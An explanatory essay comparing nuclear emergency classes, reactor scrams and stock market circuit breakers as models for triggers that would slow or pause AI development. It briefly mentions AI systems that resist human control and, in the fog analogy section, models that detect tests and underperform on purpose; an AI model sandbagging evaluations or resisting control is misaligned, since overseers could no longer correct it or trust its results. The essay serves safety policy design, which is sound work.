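# Graduated Emergency Levels and Single Stop Thresholds, and What They Suggest for an AI Pause

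## What separates a ladder of levels from a single stop

Organisations that run dangerous processes usually decide in advance how they will respond if conditions get worse. Some define a series of named levels and do more at each one, while others set a single limit and shut the process down when it crosses that limit. Nuclear plants, stock exchanges, volcano observatories and health agencies have long experience with such arrangements. Researchers and company heads are now discussing a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which developers would slow or stop their work if a condition agreed in advance were met.

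A US nuclear power plant uses both arrangements at once. Its protection system monitors readings such as pressure, flow and temperature. When one nears its safety limit, the system cuts electricity to the control rod drives and the rods fall into the core by gravity, as described in a design document on file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Scram* entry calls this a scram or reactor trip and notes that an operator can also trigger it by hand. The rods are fully in within "a handful of seconds", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*.

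People at the same plant decide whether to declare an emergency and how serious it is. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* page lists four classes in rising order: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. At the lowest level, staff prepare and share information, while at the highest, they and offsite authorities begin measures to protect the public.

A trigger is an observable condition, such as a pressure reading, that puts a response into force. A level is a named step in an ordered set, with its own trigger. An action is what people or machines must do once a level is in force. A graduated scheme, such as the emergency classes, is a set of levels in which the response grows with the danger. A single stop threshold, such as the one for a scram, is a limit that brings a complete halt when crossed, with no earlier step.

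### Four properties that people run together

A designer can make four choices separately: how many levels there are, whether a level is advisory or binding, whether entering it is automatic or a matter of judgement, and whether it describes present conditions or forecasts later ones. The word "ladder" tends to suggest a system that is gradual, advisory and left to human judgement, and "stop" one that is abrupt, binding and automatic, but a ladder can also be binding and automatic.

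The number of levels is the easiest feature to change. The NRC uses four classes for power plants but only two, Alert and Site Area Emergency, for fuel cycle facilities and other holders of nuclear materials. A level is worth having only if people respond to it differently than they do to the other levels.

A single scheme can include some levels that inform people and others that compel action. At a US nuclear plant, an Unusual Event ensures that operating staff are ready and handle information about the event systematically. An Alert puts emergency personnel on call and keeps offsite authorities up to date. A General Emergency triggers predetermined actions to protect the public. Discussions of AI often don't specify whether crossing a threshold would inform or compel. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines a red line as a limit that, if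 crossed, should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition doesn't specify whether the response would be to halt a project or to hold meetings.

Automatic entry and single stops often go together, but they are separate features. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts the possible responses to AI systems that have begun to operate outside human control. For accidents, the paper proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up beforehand and designed to reset quickly, like market halts and reactor scrams. For a system that actively resists, it proposes escalation, in which officials deliberately authorise each measure and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. The responses differ because an adversary adapts to them, whereas an accident dies down once someone breaks the connections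 that sustain it. The circuit breakers also come in three classes of severity, from automated kill switches to shutdowns across several countries, and it is hard to picture the last of these happening without somebody's decision.

A single stop can also rest on one person's judgement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety may pull the "Andon cable" to halt production.

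The NRC allows a single emergency class to cover both present and forecast failures. A Site Area Emergency covers events that "have caused (or likely will cause)" major failures of the functions that protect the public, so staff may declare it before the failure happens. Automatic stops can also act early. Some reactors have anticipatory trips, which the NRC describes as scramming the reactor at the very beginning of a disturbance to limit the upset to the plant and avoid starting its emergency equipment. By definition, a plant's safety analysis does not rely on these trips, so the fixed limit has to be good enough without them.

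### False alarms, missed alarms and lead time

A false alarm is a response to a danger that does not come, as when a fire alarm empties a block of flats because someone burnt toast. If a fire spreads and the alarm stays silent, that is a missed alarm. Lead time is the time between the trigger being met and the harm arriving. A more sensitive detector gives more lead time and misses fewer fires, but it also causes more needless evacuations, and after enough of them residents ignore the alarm.

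Suppose the residents need five minutes to get out, and smoke blocks the staircase eight minutes after the detector registers heavy smoke. An alarm that sounds at heavy smoke leaves three minutes to spare. If there is instead an intermediate level, at which a caretaker spends four minutes going up to look before sounding the alarm, the check and the evacuation take nine minutes in total, and the staircase is blocked a minute before everyone can get out.

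If the caretaker's check starts at light smoke, which the detector registers six minutes earlier, the result reverses. The caretaker finishes looking two minutes before the smoke turns heavy, and can either clear the building early or prevent an unnecessary evacuation. The check is the same as before, but it now has its own lead time instead of using up the stop's. The alarm must still sound automatically at heavy smoke, in case the fire grows so fast that the caretaker is still on the stairs.

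Hastings-Woodhouse applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Staff would have to report a worrying capability at a lower threshold than the one that triggers a pause, with "a significant buffer" between the two.

Reactor designers also guard against false alarms by requiring more than one instrument to signal a problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the protection system has several sensors and channels so that one broken part does not shut down a healthy reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a version whose logic sends a trip signal only if enough relays have tripped.

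For AI incidents, missed alarms have been the more visible problem so far. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that current reporting rules mostly wait for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from the developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can see the theft but may never see the damage, because it happens elsewhere. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with a short list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must report however few the cases, and Gomez and colleagues want a similar list for AI.

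They also applied their own criteria to ten incidents. They classed five as "escalate", meaning that countries should coordinate a response, two as "alert", meaning that countries should share information or offer support, and three as "discard". One of the alerts concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had caused little harm but could have caused much more. With only two outcomes, officials would have had to treat it as an international emergency or ignore it. Because they tested their own criteria, and only on paper, the exercise is evidence that a middle level can help sort cases sensibly but much weaker evidence that it would protect anyone.

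### What an AI pause would stop

A developer makes an AI model through a training run, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights while processing text, images or practice tasks. The run begins with pre-training on a large amount of general data. Post-training then improves the model in particular fields and adds safety features. The amount of calculation, called compute, strongly affects what the model can do. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

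A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, and much of that use is now AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop that could follow. AI systems write the code and run the experiments, which in effect enlarges and speeds up the research staff. This staff produces better AI systems, which then join it. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement. An "intelligence explosion" would be the extreme case, in which years of progress take months or less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research work AI systems carried out on their own, with people supervising only in broad outline, rose from 1% to 26%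 between March and August 2026.

Each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. Whether the loop would speed up or slow down depends on which effect is stronger. Economists measure this balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research. At 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

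Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, and the estimates come from limited data and simplified models. Experiments need compute, and limited evidence suggests that software advances alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. Some tasks may resist automation, and training runs, which can take three months or more, also limit the pace of progress. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys the skeptical literature, in which some writers question the assumption that growth will accelerate and others question what greater "intelligence" would achieve in practice.

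The process was also still incomplete in late 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as "not there yet" and not inevitable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (30 November). The same report cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

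A "pause" could mean stopping any of several things. The compute governance proposal would block training runs above a critical amount of compute, a single stop threshold that its designers call a "Compute Pause Button". It relies on the size of a run to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse adds checkpoints within the life of one model, for instance before pre-training, internal use and each grant of wider permissions. The choice matters because existing models could keep doing research during a halt to large training runs, and developers could keep improving models after their main training. A pause aimed at the loop of AI improving AI would have to cover both.

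People who want to slow AI development disagree about whether anything short of a stop is worth having. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up, but Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring safeguards before AI systems cross each of a series of thresholds, which is a graduated scheme in outline. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

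Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not remove the danger, so the driver has to stop. The comparison depends on the fog, because a driver who gets no sign of the edge before reaching it has no trigger for an intermediate level. If there were marker posts at known distances from the edge, the driver could reasonably slow at the first and stop at the last. It is unclear whether AI development has any such posts, and the tools for finding them are poor. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the testing of AI models as a young science and warns that a model may be able to tell a test from real use and underperform on purpose.

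Older safety systems are worth studying because they have records of alarms that worked and alarms that did not, while AI has almost none. According to Scientific American, Anthropic named arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model when it floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Speed is another reason to study older systems. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outrun normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their measures beforehand. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does now, a five-week review of whether to move up a level would take as long as about a year's worth of progress at today's pace. Reactor engineers have long used scrams, or emergency shutdowns, for dangers that develop too fast for a meeting, but they have physical quantities to measure and known limits to compare them with, which AI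 developers so far lack. The older systems are therefore more likely to suggest a design than a numerical threshold, and the main thing to learn from them is when intermediate levels add protection and when they only add delay.

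## US nuclear plants: four emergency classes beside an automatic shutdown

The four emergency classes date from the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In November 1980, the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued criteria for emergency plans, with an appendix that listed the kinds of events in each class. The appendix gave no instrument readings, so each plant's operator had to work out which readings on its own equipment would indicate such an event.

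The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, wrote a common guide to that task, NEI 99-01. The NRC has endorsed the guide's sixth revision, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), as a way of meeting the federal rules. Two plants that follow it should declare the same class for similar events.

### What each class sets in motion

The NRC defines the classes by how much plant safety has declined or may soon decline, and by how much radiation people outside the plant could receive. It compares this dose with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protective action guides, the doses at which officials should consider sheltering or moving the public.

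| Class | Condition | On site | Off site | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be slipping, or a security threat has begun; no release that needs an offsite response | Operating staff get ready and handle information systematically | Authorities receive notice | No action expected |
| Alert | Actual or possible substantial loss of safety, or an attack that endangers staff or equipment; any release far below the EPA guides | Emergency personnel stand by and check radiation levels if necessary | Authorities receive current information on the plant | No action expected |
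| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public; any release below the EPA guides beyond the site boundary | Staff fill the response centres and send out monitoring teams | Authorities consult with the plant; evacuation personnel go to their posts | Government updates |
| General Emergency | Actual or imminent severe core damage that could breach containment, or attackers in control of the plant; releases may exceed the EPA guides off site | Staff assess measurements continuously | Authorities consult with the plant and add measures as releases require | Predetermined protection, such as sheltering or evacuation |

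Until a General Emergency is declared, people living nearby have little to do except listen for news. During a Site Area Emergency, those who would run an evacuation are already at their posts, although officials do not yet expect to need one.

### From an instrument reading to a class

A control-room crew needs something more precise than these definitions. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes emergency action levels (EALs) as observable triggers that each plant sets in advance for its own site. In NEI's guide, every EAL belongs to an initiating condition, a general description of what has gone wrong. The guide also lists the operating modes, such as full power or refuelling, in which each initiating condition applies.

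For a release of radioactive gas, the initiating condition for a General Emergency is an offsite dose of more than 1,000 millirem, the level in the EPA guide. The threshold is 100 millirem for a Site Area Emergency and 10 for an Alert. Even the highest threshold is low compared with lethal doses. Lochbaum (2015), in *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the normal yearly limit for a plant worker as 5,000 millirem and the dose that would kill half the people exposed as at least 400,000.

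A plant's radiation monitors do not directly measure the dose to people off site, so engineers calculate in advance which readings would correspond to a given dose. For an Alert, they assume certain weather and a certain mix of radioactive substances, then work out which reading would correspond to 10 millirem off site in an hour. If the monitor stays above that reading for 15 minutes, the plant has met the emergency action level (EAL) for an Alert. Once staff have a dose estimate based on the actual weather, they use that instead.

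A release qualifies as an Unusual Event only if it exceeds twice the plant's ordinary limit for at least 60 minutes. A release at four times the limit for 30 minutes does not qualify, because NEI does not allow averaging.

The release EALs apply in every operating mode, but many others apply only in some. During refuelling, for example, staff open systems that must stay closed at full power, so they need different signs of trouble. Staff use the EALs for the mode the plant was in when the event began. Without that rule, a scram could change which EALs applied, because shutting down the reactor changes its mode.

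To prevent false alarms, NEI's guide says that staff have to confirm that a reading is genuine, for instance by checking a related instrument. Plants should not define an EAL as "off-scale high", because a broken instrument can give the same reading. The guide also covers late alarms. If the emergency director, who manages the response, judges that the plant is about to meet an EAL, the director should declare the class as though it already had.

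### Losing electrical power

A plant's safety systems normally run on alternating current (AC) from the grid, with backup sources such as diesel generators on site. Batteries supply direct current (DC) to the equipment that monitors and controls those systems.

Lochbaum describes how the emergency class rises at the Hatch plant in Georgia as power supplies fail. Staff declare an Unusual Event when essential circuits have been without grid power for more than 15 minutes. They move to an Alert when only one backup source remains, and to a Site Area Emergency if that source fails too. They declare a General Emergency if the plant has neither grid nor backup power for a prolonged period. NEI's guide also sets a 15-minute wait for the Alert and the Site Area Emergency, so that a momentary interruption does not set off a response.

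What counts as "prolonged" depends on the plant. Operators analyse how long their reactor could cope without any AC power, and NEI uses that period to separate a Site Area Emergency from a General Emergency. Staff should declare a General Emergency before the period runs out if they think they are unlikely to restore power in time, or if instruments show that the core is not losing enough heat.

Suppose a plant can cope with a power outage for four hours, and an hour into the outage the grid company reports that repairs will take ten hours. If staff have no realistic way to restart a generator, they should declare a General Emergency then, which gives local officials three hours to move people before the coping period ends. NEI advises against counting on repairs that will probably fail, since waiting for them would use up that time.

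If the batteries fail too, leaving the plant without any AC power or vital DC power for 15 minutes, NEI's guide calls for a General Emergency regardless of the coping period. By then staff have lost the power needed to cool the reactor and much of their ability to monitor it.

NEI gave power loss its own set of EALs partly because studies of accident risk found that long blackouts contribute heavily to the chance of core damage at many reactors. It also wanted a General Emergency to be declared before the physical barriers around the fuel failed.

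### Counting barriers

Three barriers stand between the fuel and the environment. Metal tubes, called cladding, hold the fuel. The reactor vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water around it, and a containment structure encloses the vessel and pipes. Staff judge whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost, and the combination determines the class:

- **Alert:** the plant has lost, or may be losing, either the cladding or the coolant system.
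- **Site Area Emergency:** it has lost, or may be losing, any two of the three barriers.
- **General Emergency:** it has lost two barriers and has lost, or may be losing, the remaining one.

NEI gives more weight to the two inner barriers, the cladding and the coolant system, than to the containment. A containment problem alone can lead to an Unusual Event, but it does not meet the barrier condition for an Alert.

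Staff base each judgement on a measurement where one is available. For example, they count the cladding as lost when radioactive iodine in the coolant rises above the level expected when roughly 2% to 5% of the cladding is damaged.

One measurement can also change the status of two barriers. In a boiling water reactor, one of the two main US types, water normally covers the fuel. If staff cannot bring the water back above the top of the fuel and keep it there, they count the coolant system as lost and the cladding as potentially lost. They then declare a Site Area Emergency, even if they have not declared an Alert.

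The same result follows if staff cannot determine the water level. NEI reasons that if the crew cannot tell whether the core has enough cooling, the fuel is already under serious threat. A missing measurement can therefore raise the class, so staff are not tempted to treat a missing reading as a sign of safety. AI developers could adopt a comparable rule and tighten safeguards when evaluators can no longer establish what a model can do.

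A similar caution explains why a General Emergency does not require all three barriers to fail. After severe core damage, engineers have trouble predicting whether the containment will hold. NEI therefore advises that an intact containment is not enough reason by itself to stay at a Site Area Emergency. By the time anyone could prove that the containment had failed, radioactive material could escape.

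### The most serious condition sets the class

An accident often meets several EALs at once. Staff identify all of them and declare the highest class that any one requires. In Lochbaum's example, staff at a plant with four Unusual Event conditions and one Site Area Emergency condition declare a Site Area Emergency.

The four classes are ordered by severity, but plant staff can declare a higher one without first declaring those below it. An earthquake that cut off the grid and disabled every generator would meet the condition for a Site Area Emergency within 15 minutes, and staff could declare it immediately if they expected the outage to last that long. Requiring them to declare an Unusual Event and an Alert first would leave people less time to prepare an evacuation.

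Under this rule, conditions in the same class do not add up. Two Alerts at once, even at two reactors on the same site, are still an Alert. That could understate the danger if two separate faults needed the same workers or made each other worse. The barrier count is a partial exception, since engineers worked out beforehand what it means for two or three barriers to fail together. For combinations nobody foresaw, NEI relies on the emergency director, who may declare any class whose general definition fits the situation.

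A more elaborate formula might reflect combined risks better, but it would be harder to use. The control-room crew make the first classification, often with little help and while trying to bring the reactor under control. They can find the worst condition on a chart much faster than they can weigh ten conditions against each other.

### Where the automatic shutdown fits

A scram can happen without anyone first declaring any of the four emergency classes, so the intermediate levels cannot delay the shutdown.

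A successful scram need not lead to an emergency declaration either. NEI's guide has no initiating condition for a shutdown that works, because the plant has done what its designers intended. If another reading briefly crosses an EAL as part of the plant's normal response and everything operates as expected, staff do not declare an emergency for that reason. The NRC handles the vast majority of reported events as routine, outside its incident response programme.

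A failed scram does call for a declaration, and the class depends on what happens next. If the automatic system fails but operators shut down the reactor from the main controls, they declare an Unusual Event. If their attempts at those controls also fail, they declare an Alert, even if someone then shuts it down from elsewhere in the plant, for instance by opening electrical breakers. If every attempt fails and the reactor's heat is becoming hard to remove, they declare a Site Area Emergency. Damage to the barriers or a large release could raise the class to General Emergency.

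Operators may recover from a failed automatic scram before anyone has time to make a declaration, but they must still declare an Unusual Event because the failure is a warning about the protection system. The graduated scheme therefore covers the possibility that the single stop will fail.

Workers can also declare an emergency because they are unsure whether a scram succeeded. In February 2006, the protection system at the LaSalle plant in Illinois automatically shut down one of the reactors in response to a limit. Workers declared a Site Area Emergency because they could not at first confirm that three control rods had gone all the way in.

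A scram stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, which pumps and other equipment must remove. For that reason, NEI applies the power-loss and barrier conditions to a reactor in "hot shutdown", when the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. A reactor can shut down as planned and still reach a General Emergency if it loses cooling afterwards.

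### What people can do that control rods cannot

Plants use the classes to bring in workers, inform officials and prepare the public, none of which a shutdown system can do. The Hatch plan described by Lochbaum has 26 emergency workers on every shift, not counting many of the security staff, and another 17 who can arrive within an hour. The regular shift can handle an Unusual Event, but at higher classes the plant calls more people to its response centres.

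These workers have different jobs from the control-room operators. One team studies trends and answers technical questions, such as how long a pool of used fuel would take to boil if its cooling failed. Another team repairs equipment or installs temporary replacements. Others measure radiation in the surrounding air, water and soil, and estimate the doses people could receive. If the plant called the 17 additional workers only when the core began to melt, rather than at an earlier class, it would spend the first hour of the worst phase without them.

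The company recommends what the public outside the plant should do, but state and local authorities decide. NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* describes a planning zone extending about 10 miles from each plant, where officials may tell people to evacuate or stay indoors. They may also distribute potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. A second zone, extending 50 miles, is for testing food and water.

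Planners expect to evacuate a smaller, keyhole-shaped area first, covering everyone within two miles of the plant and people up to five miles downwind. Staying indoors often provides weaker protection. According to the Hatch plan, a person inside a wooden house would receive 90% of the outdoor dose from a passing radioactive cloud, or 60% in the basement. Officials have to weigh that protection against the time an evacuation would take, because people caught outside or in their cars would have none.

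An evacuation can also injure and kill people, so officials have good reason not to order one for every problem. An Alert lets them prepare for an evacuation with little disruption to the public.

The plans have weaknesses. Lochbaum notes that the minimum staffing levels assumed an emergency at only one reactor on a site, which the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan disproved. Plants and governments hold a large joint exercise at least every two years, but the public does not take part. Planners assume that everyone will hear the sirens and know what to do.

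### How often plants declare each class

US plants declared 29 Unusual Events, three Alerts, and no Site Area or General Emergencies in 2013, according to Lochbaum. Unusual Events, the lowest class, made up about nine in ten declarations. When Lochbaum wrote in January 2015, the most recent Site Area Emergency was the one declared at LaSalle in 2006. NEI reports that no US plant has declared a General Emergency since the criteria were established.

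Plants can declare the lowest class often because a false alarm takes little more than some staff time and a few phone calls. The frequent declarations also give staff practice at recognising and reporting trouble. The absence of a General Emergency, the highest class, leaves the most important step almost untested at US plants. The evidence for that step comes from exercises, which cannot show how quickly frightened families would leave. NEI says that communities have used their nuclear emergency plans more often for other hazards, such as hurricanes, which is some evidence that the plans are useful.

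### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent NRC work has focused on how plants plan their response to emergencies. In September 2025 the agency revised its emergency planning guide, adding advice on alert systems and how often plants should review their plans, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Biannual Emergency Prep for U.S. Nuclear Reactors* (2025). A new licensing framework for commercial reactors followed on 30 March 2026 (date from Congress.wiki's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*). It lets operators choose between the traditional, detailed planning requirements and a performance-based version that focuses on whether the plan works.

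On 1 July 2026, NRC (2026) announced a proposal to offer that choice to all types of reactor. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The detailed text, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also change the zone in which a General Emergency prompts immediate, predetermined protection. The standard distance is 10 miles, but under the proposal it would generally be between 2 and 10 miles. For reactors with a thermal output below 300 megawatts, the zone could end at the site boundary. The proposal would also remove the separate 50-mile zone for food and water, although plans would still have to explain how officials would keep contaminated food and water from people.

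The NRC bases the smaller zones on decades of studies suggesting that the original 1978 analysis was too cautious. It argues that a predetermined evacuation makes sense when officials have little time, but that they can respond to measurements when an accident develops slowly. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which recommends a zone of 3 to 5 kilometres (roughly 2 to 3 miles) around large reactors where officials would take urgent action before any significant release.

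Under the proposal, the NRC would still count emergency classification among the functions most important to public safety. Before changing how it classifies emergencies, a plant would still have to assess whether the change would make its emergency plan less effective. It would no longer have to do this for changes to less important parts of the plan.

The NRC is also considering whether the response to a General Emergency could do more harm than the radiation. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* describes a petition to require that protective actions be likely to do more good than harm. In one scenario, the petitioner estimated that prolonged displacement would cause 12 times as many deaths among the public as radiation exposure. That ratio is the petitioner's, but the NRC acknowledges studies in which long displacement led to additional deaths among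 vulnerable people. If the petitioner is even partly right, planners who set the trigger for evacuation should consider the deaths caused by evacuating unnecessarily as well as those caused by failing to evacuate when needed.

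## Stock market halts in the United States and China

Nuclear plants keep automatic shutdown separate from their emergency classes, but US stock exchanges combine automatic halts and graduated levels in one system. The first two levels halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. No one has to judge how serious the situation is before a halt takes effect.

The scheme, called a market-wide circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls by a set percentage in one day. CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020), a guide to the rule for trading firms, describes it as a response to declines that "may exhaust market liquidity". Liquidity is the supply of people willing to trade near the current price. When it runs out, even a modest sale can push a price down far.

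### Three levels and a clock

The exchanges measure each fall from the previous day's close. The last column shows the triggers for an index that closed at 5,000.

| Level | Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 4,650 |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt | 4,350 |
| 3 | 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 4,000 |

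Suppose the index closes at 5,000 on Monday and drops to 4,650 at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. Trading stops until 11:15. The index then climbs to 4,700, but at noon it slips to 4,640. Trading continues, because Level 1 can halt the market only once a day. If the index reaches 4,350 at 2 p.m., trading stops again. If it gets there at 3:30, trading continues. A fall to 4,000 at any time closes the market. If the index ends Tuesday at 4,400, Wednesday's triggers are 4,092, 3,828 and 3,520.

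Without the once-a-day limit, an index hovering around 4,650 could trigger repeated halts. Each halt ends after 15 minutes whether or not prices have recovered, so the index may still be close to the trigger when trading resumes. Under the limit, only a much larger fall can cause another halt.

The 3:25 cut-off leaves time for trading to resume before the market closes at 4 p.m. A halt that began just before the cut-off would end at about 3:40. One that began at 3:45 would last until the close, and the rule stops trading for the rest of the day only after a 20% fall.

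Because the triggers reset every day, a slow decline can avoid setting them off. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% in the week to 20 November 2026, but its largest one-day fall was 3.70%, according to STL.News' *U.S. Stock Market Weekly Update Ending Nov. 20, 2026* (2026). It had regained about three quarters of that weekly loss by the close reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) on 2 December. Investors have time to think during a slow decline, so the lack of a halt may not matter much. It would matter more for a limit on how much an AI model could improve between two tests, because a developer could make a large improvement in small steps that each stayed within the limit.

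During a halt, exchanges accept new orders and cancellations but do not match buyers with sellers. Trading in each share then resumes with an auction that matches the waiting orders at one price. Connault (2020), of the stock exchange IEX, points out that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the length of the halt makes sense only if people use the time. The halt does not remove the reasons for selling, and prices may fall again when it ends.

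The index can hardly fall to the next threshold during a halt, because nobody is trading. For most of the day, the US market will therefore pause after a 7% fall before it reaches 13%. A nuclear accident, by contrast, can worsen while staff are still responding to an Alert.

This automatic system still relies on people to stop trading at one exchange, CME in Chicago. CME trades futures, which are contracts based on the later value of an index. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, CME staff stopped trading by hand in March 2020 after hearing of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

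### How the exchanges arrived at 7, 13 and 20 percent

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The following year the exchanges agreed to halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls equaled 12% and 19% at the time. As share prices rose over the next decade, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, then about 5.4% and 8.5%, and the Dow kept rising.

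The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen 350 points, which was only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06. The Dow then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second trigger. Because this happened in the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day, down 7.2%.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, concluded that the triggers were far too low. The Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 days since 1945, and the staff found little sign that liquidity was running out. The MWCB Working Group describes a widely held view that the halts may have added to the selling. The second trigger was close to the first and would end trading for the day, so people who wanted to sell had reason to do so as soon as the market reopened.

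In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and moved the levels much further apart, to 10%, 20% and 30%. These levels proved too high for the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because Level 1 did not apply after 2:30.

CME did have a safeguard that worked on a shorter timescale. At about 2:45, CME paused trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% drop. Prices began to recover at around the same time, but the timing alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

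The SEC approved the current rule in 2012. It lowered the levels to 7%, 13% and 20%, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and reset the triggers daily instead of quarterly. It also cut the shortest halts from 30 minutes to 15, moved the cut-off to 3:25 and introduced the once-a-day limit. The new first trigger was a compromise between one that had halted the market needlessly and one that had failed to halt it during a crash. The MWCB Working Group acknowledges that nobody can set these levels with "surgical precision".

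### The four halts of March 2020

The present rule first halted the market in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index reached Level 1 four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

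Three of the halts began within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, and the one on 9 March could have come sooner. The rule relies on the official index, which uses a share's previous closing price until that share trades. Some shares on the New York Stock Exchange took minutes to open, so the index was out of date when the market was moving fastest. Connault calculated that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier.

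The SEC asked the exchanges to study the halts, which meant they were reviewing their own system. They formed the MWCB Working Group with FINRA, which oversees brokers, and advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities and other firms. The group compared the four days of halts with January 2020, which had been calm, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May. For each period, it measured how much quoted prices moved from second to second, how many shares were available at the best prices and how many changed hands in auctions.

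The system worked as intended. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with a morning halt, the combined share volume of the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as that of January's opening auctions. Quoted prices moved more than usual on the four days, but soon after reopening they moved about as much as on other volatile days that spring. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm.

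There is stronger evidence that the halts worked as designed than that they calmed traders. Prices are often most volatile in the first 15 minutes of the day, so they might have settled after the three early halts anyway. The midday halt on 18 March is a better test, but it is only one case. The market fell further when trading resumed that day, then recovered in the afternoon.

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which used detailed trading data on companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. On average, selling pressure eased after the halts and prices became more informative. The paper found no significant difference between companies inside and outside the index. Because trading stopped in both groups, this comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt.

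The federation also found a possible drawback to market-wide halts. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after one than after a halt in a single share.

The MWCB Working Group recommended making the rule permanent without changing the levels or the length of the halts. It rejected starting the rule later in the trading day or raising the trigger for the first minutes of trading, because investors would have less protection when prices were moving most. It also wanted a separate organisation to calculate the index as a backup, and yearly tests for important trading firms.

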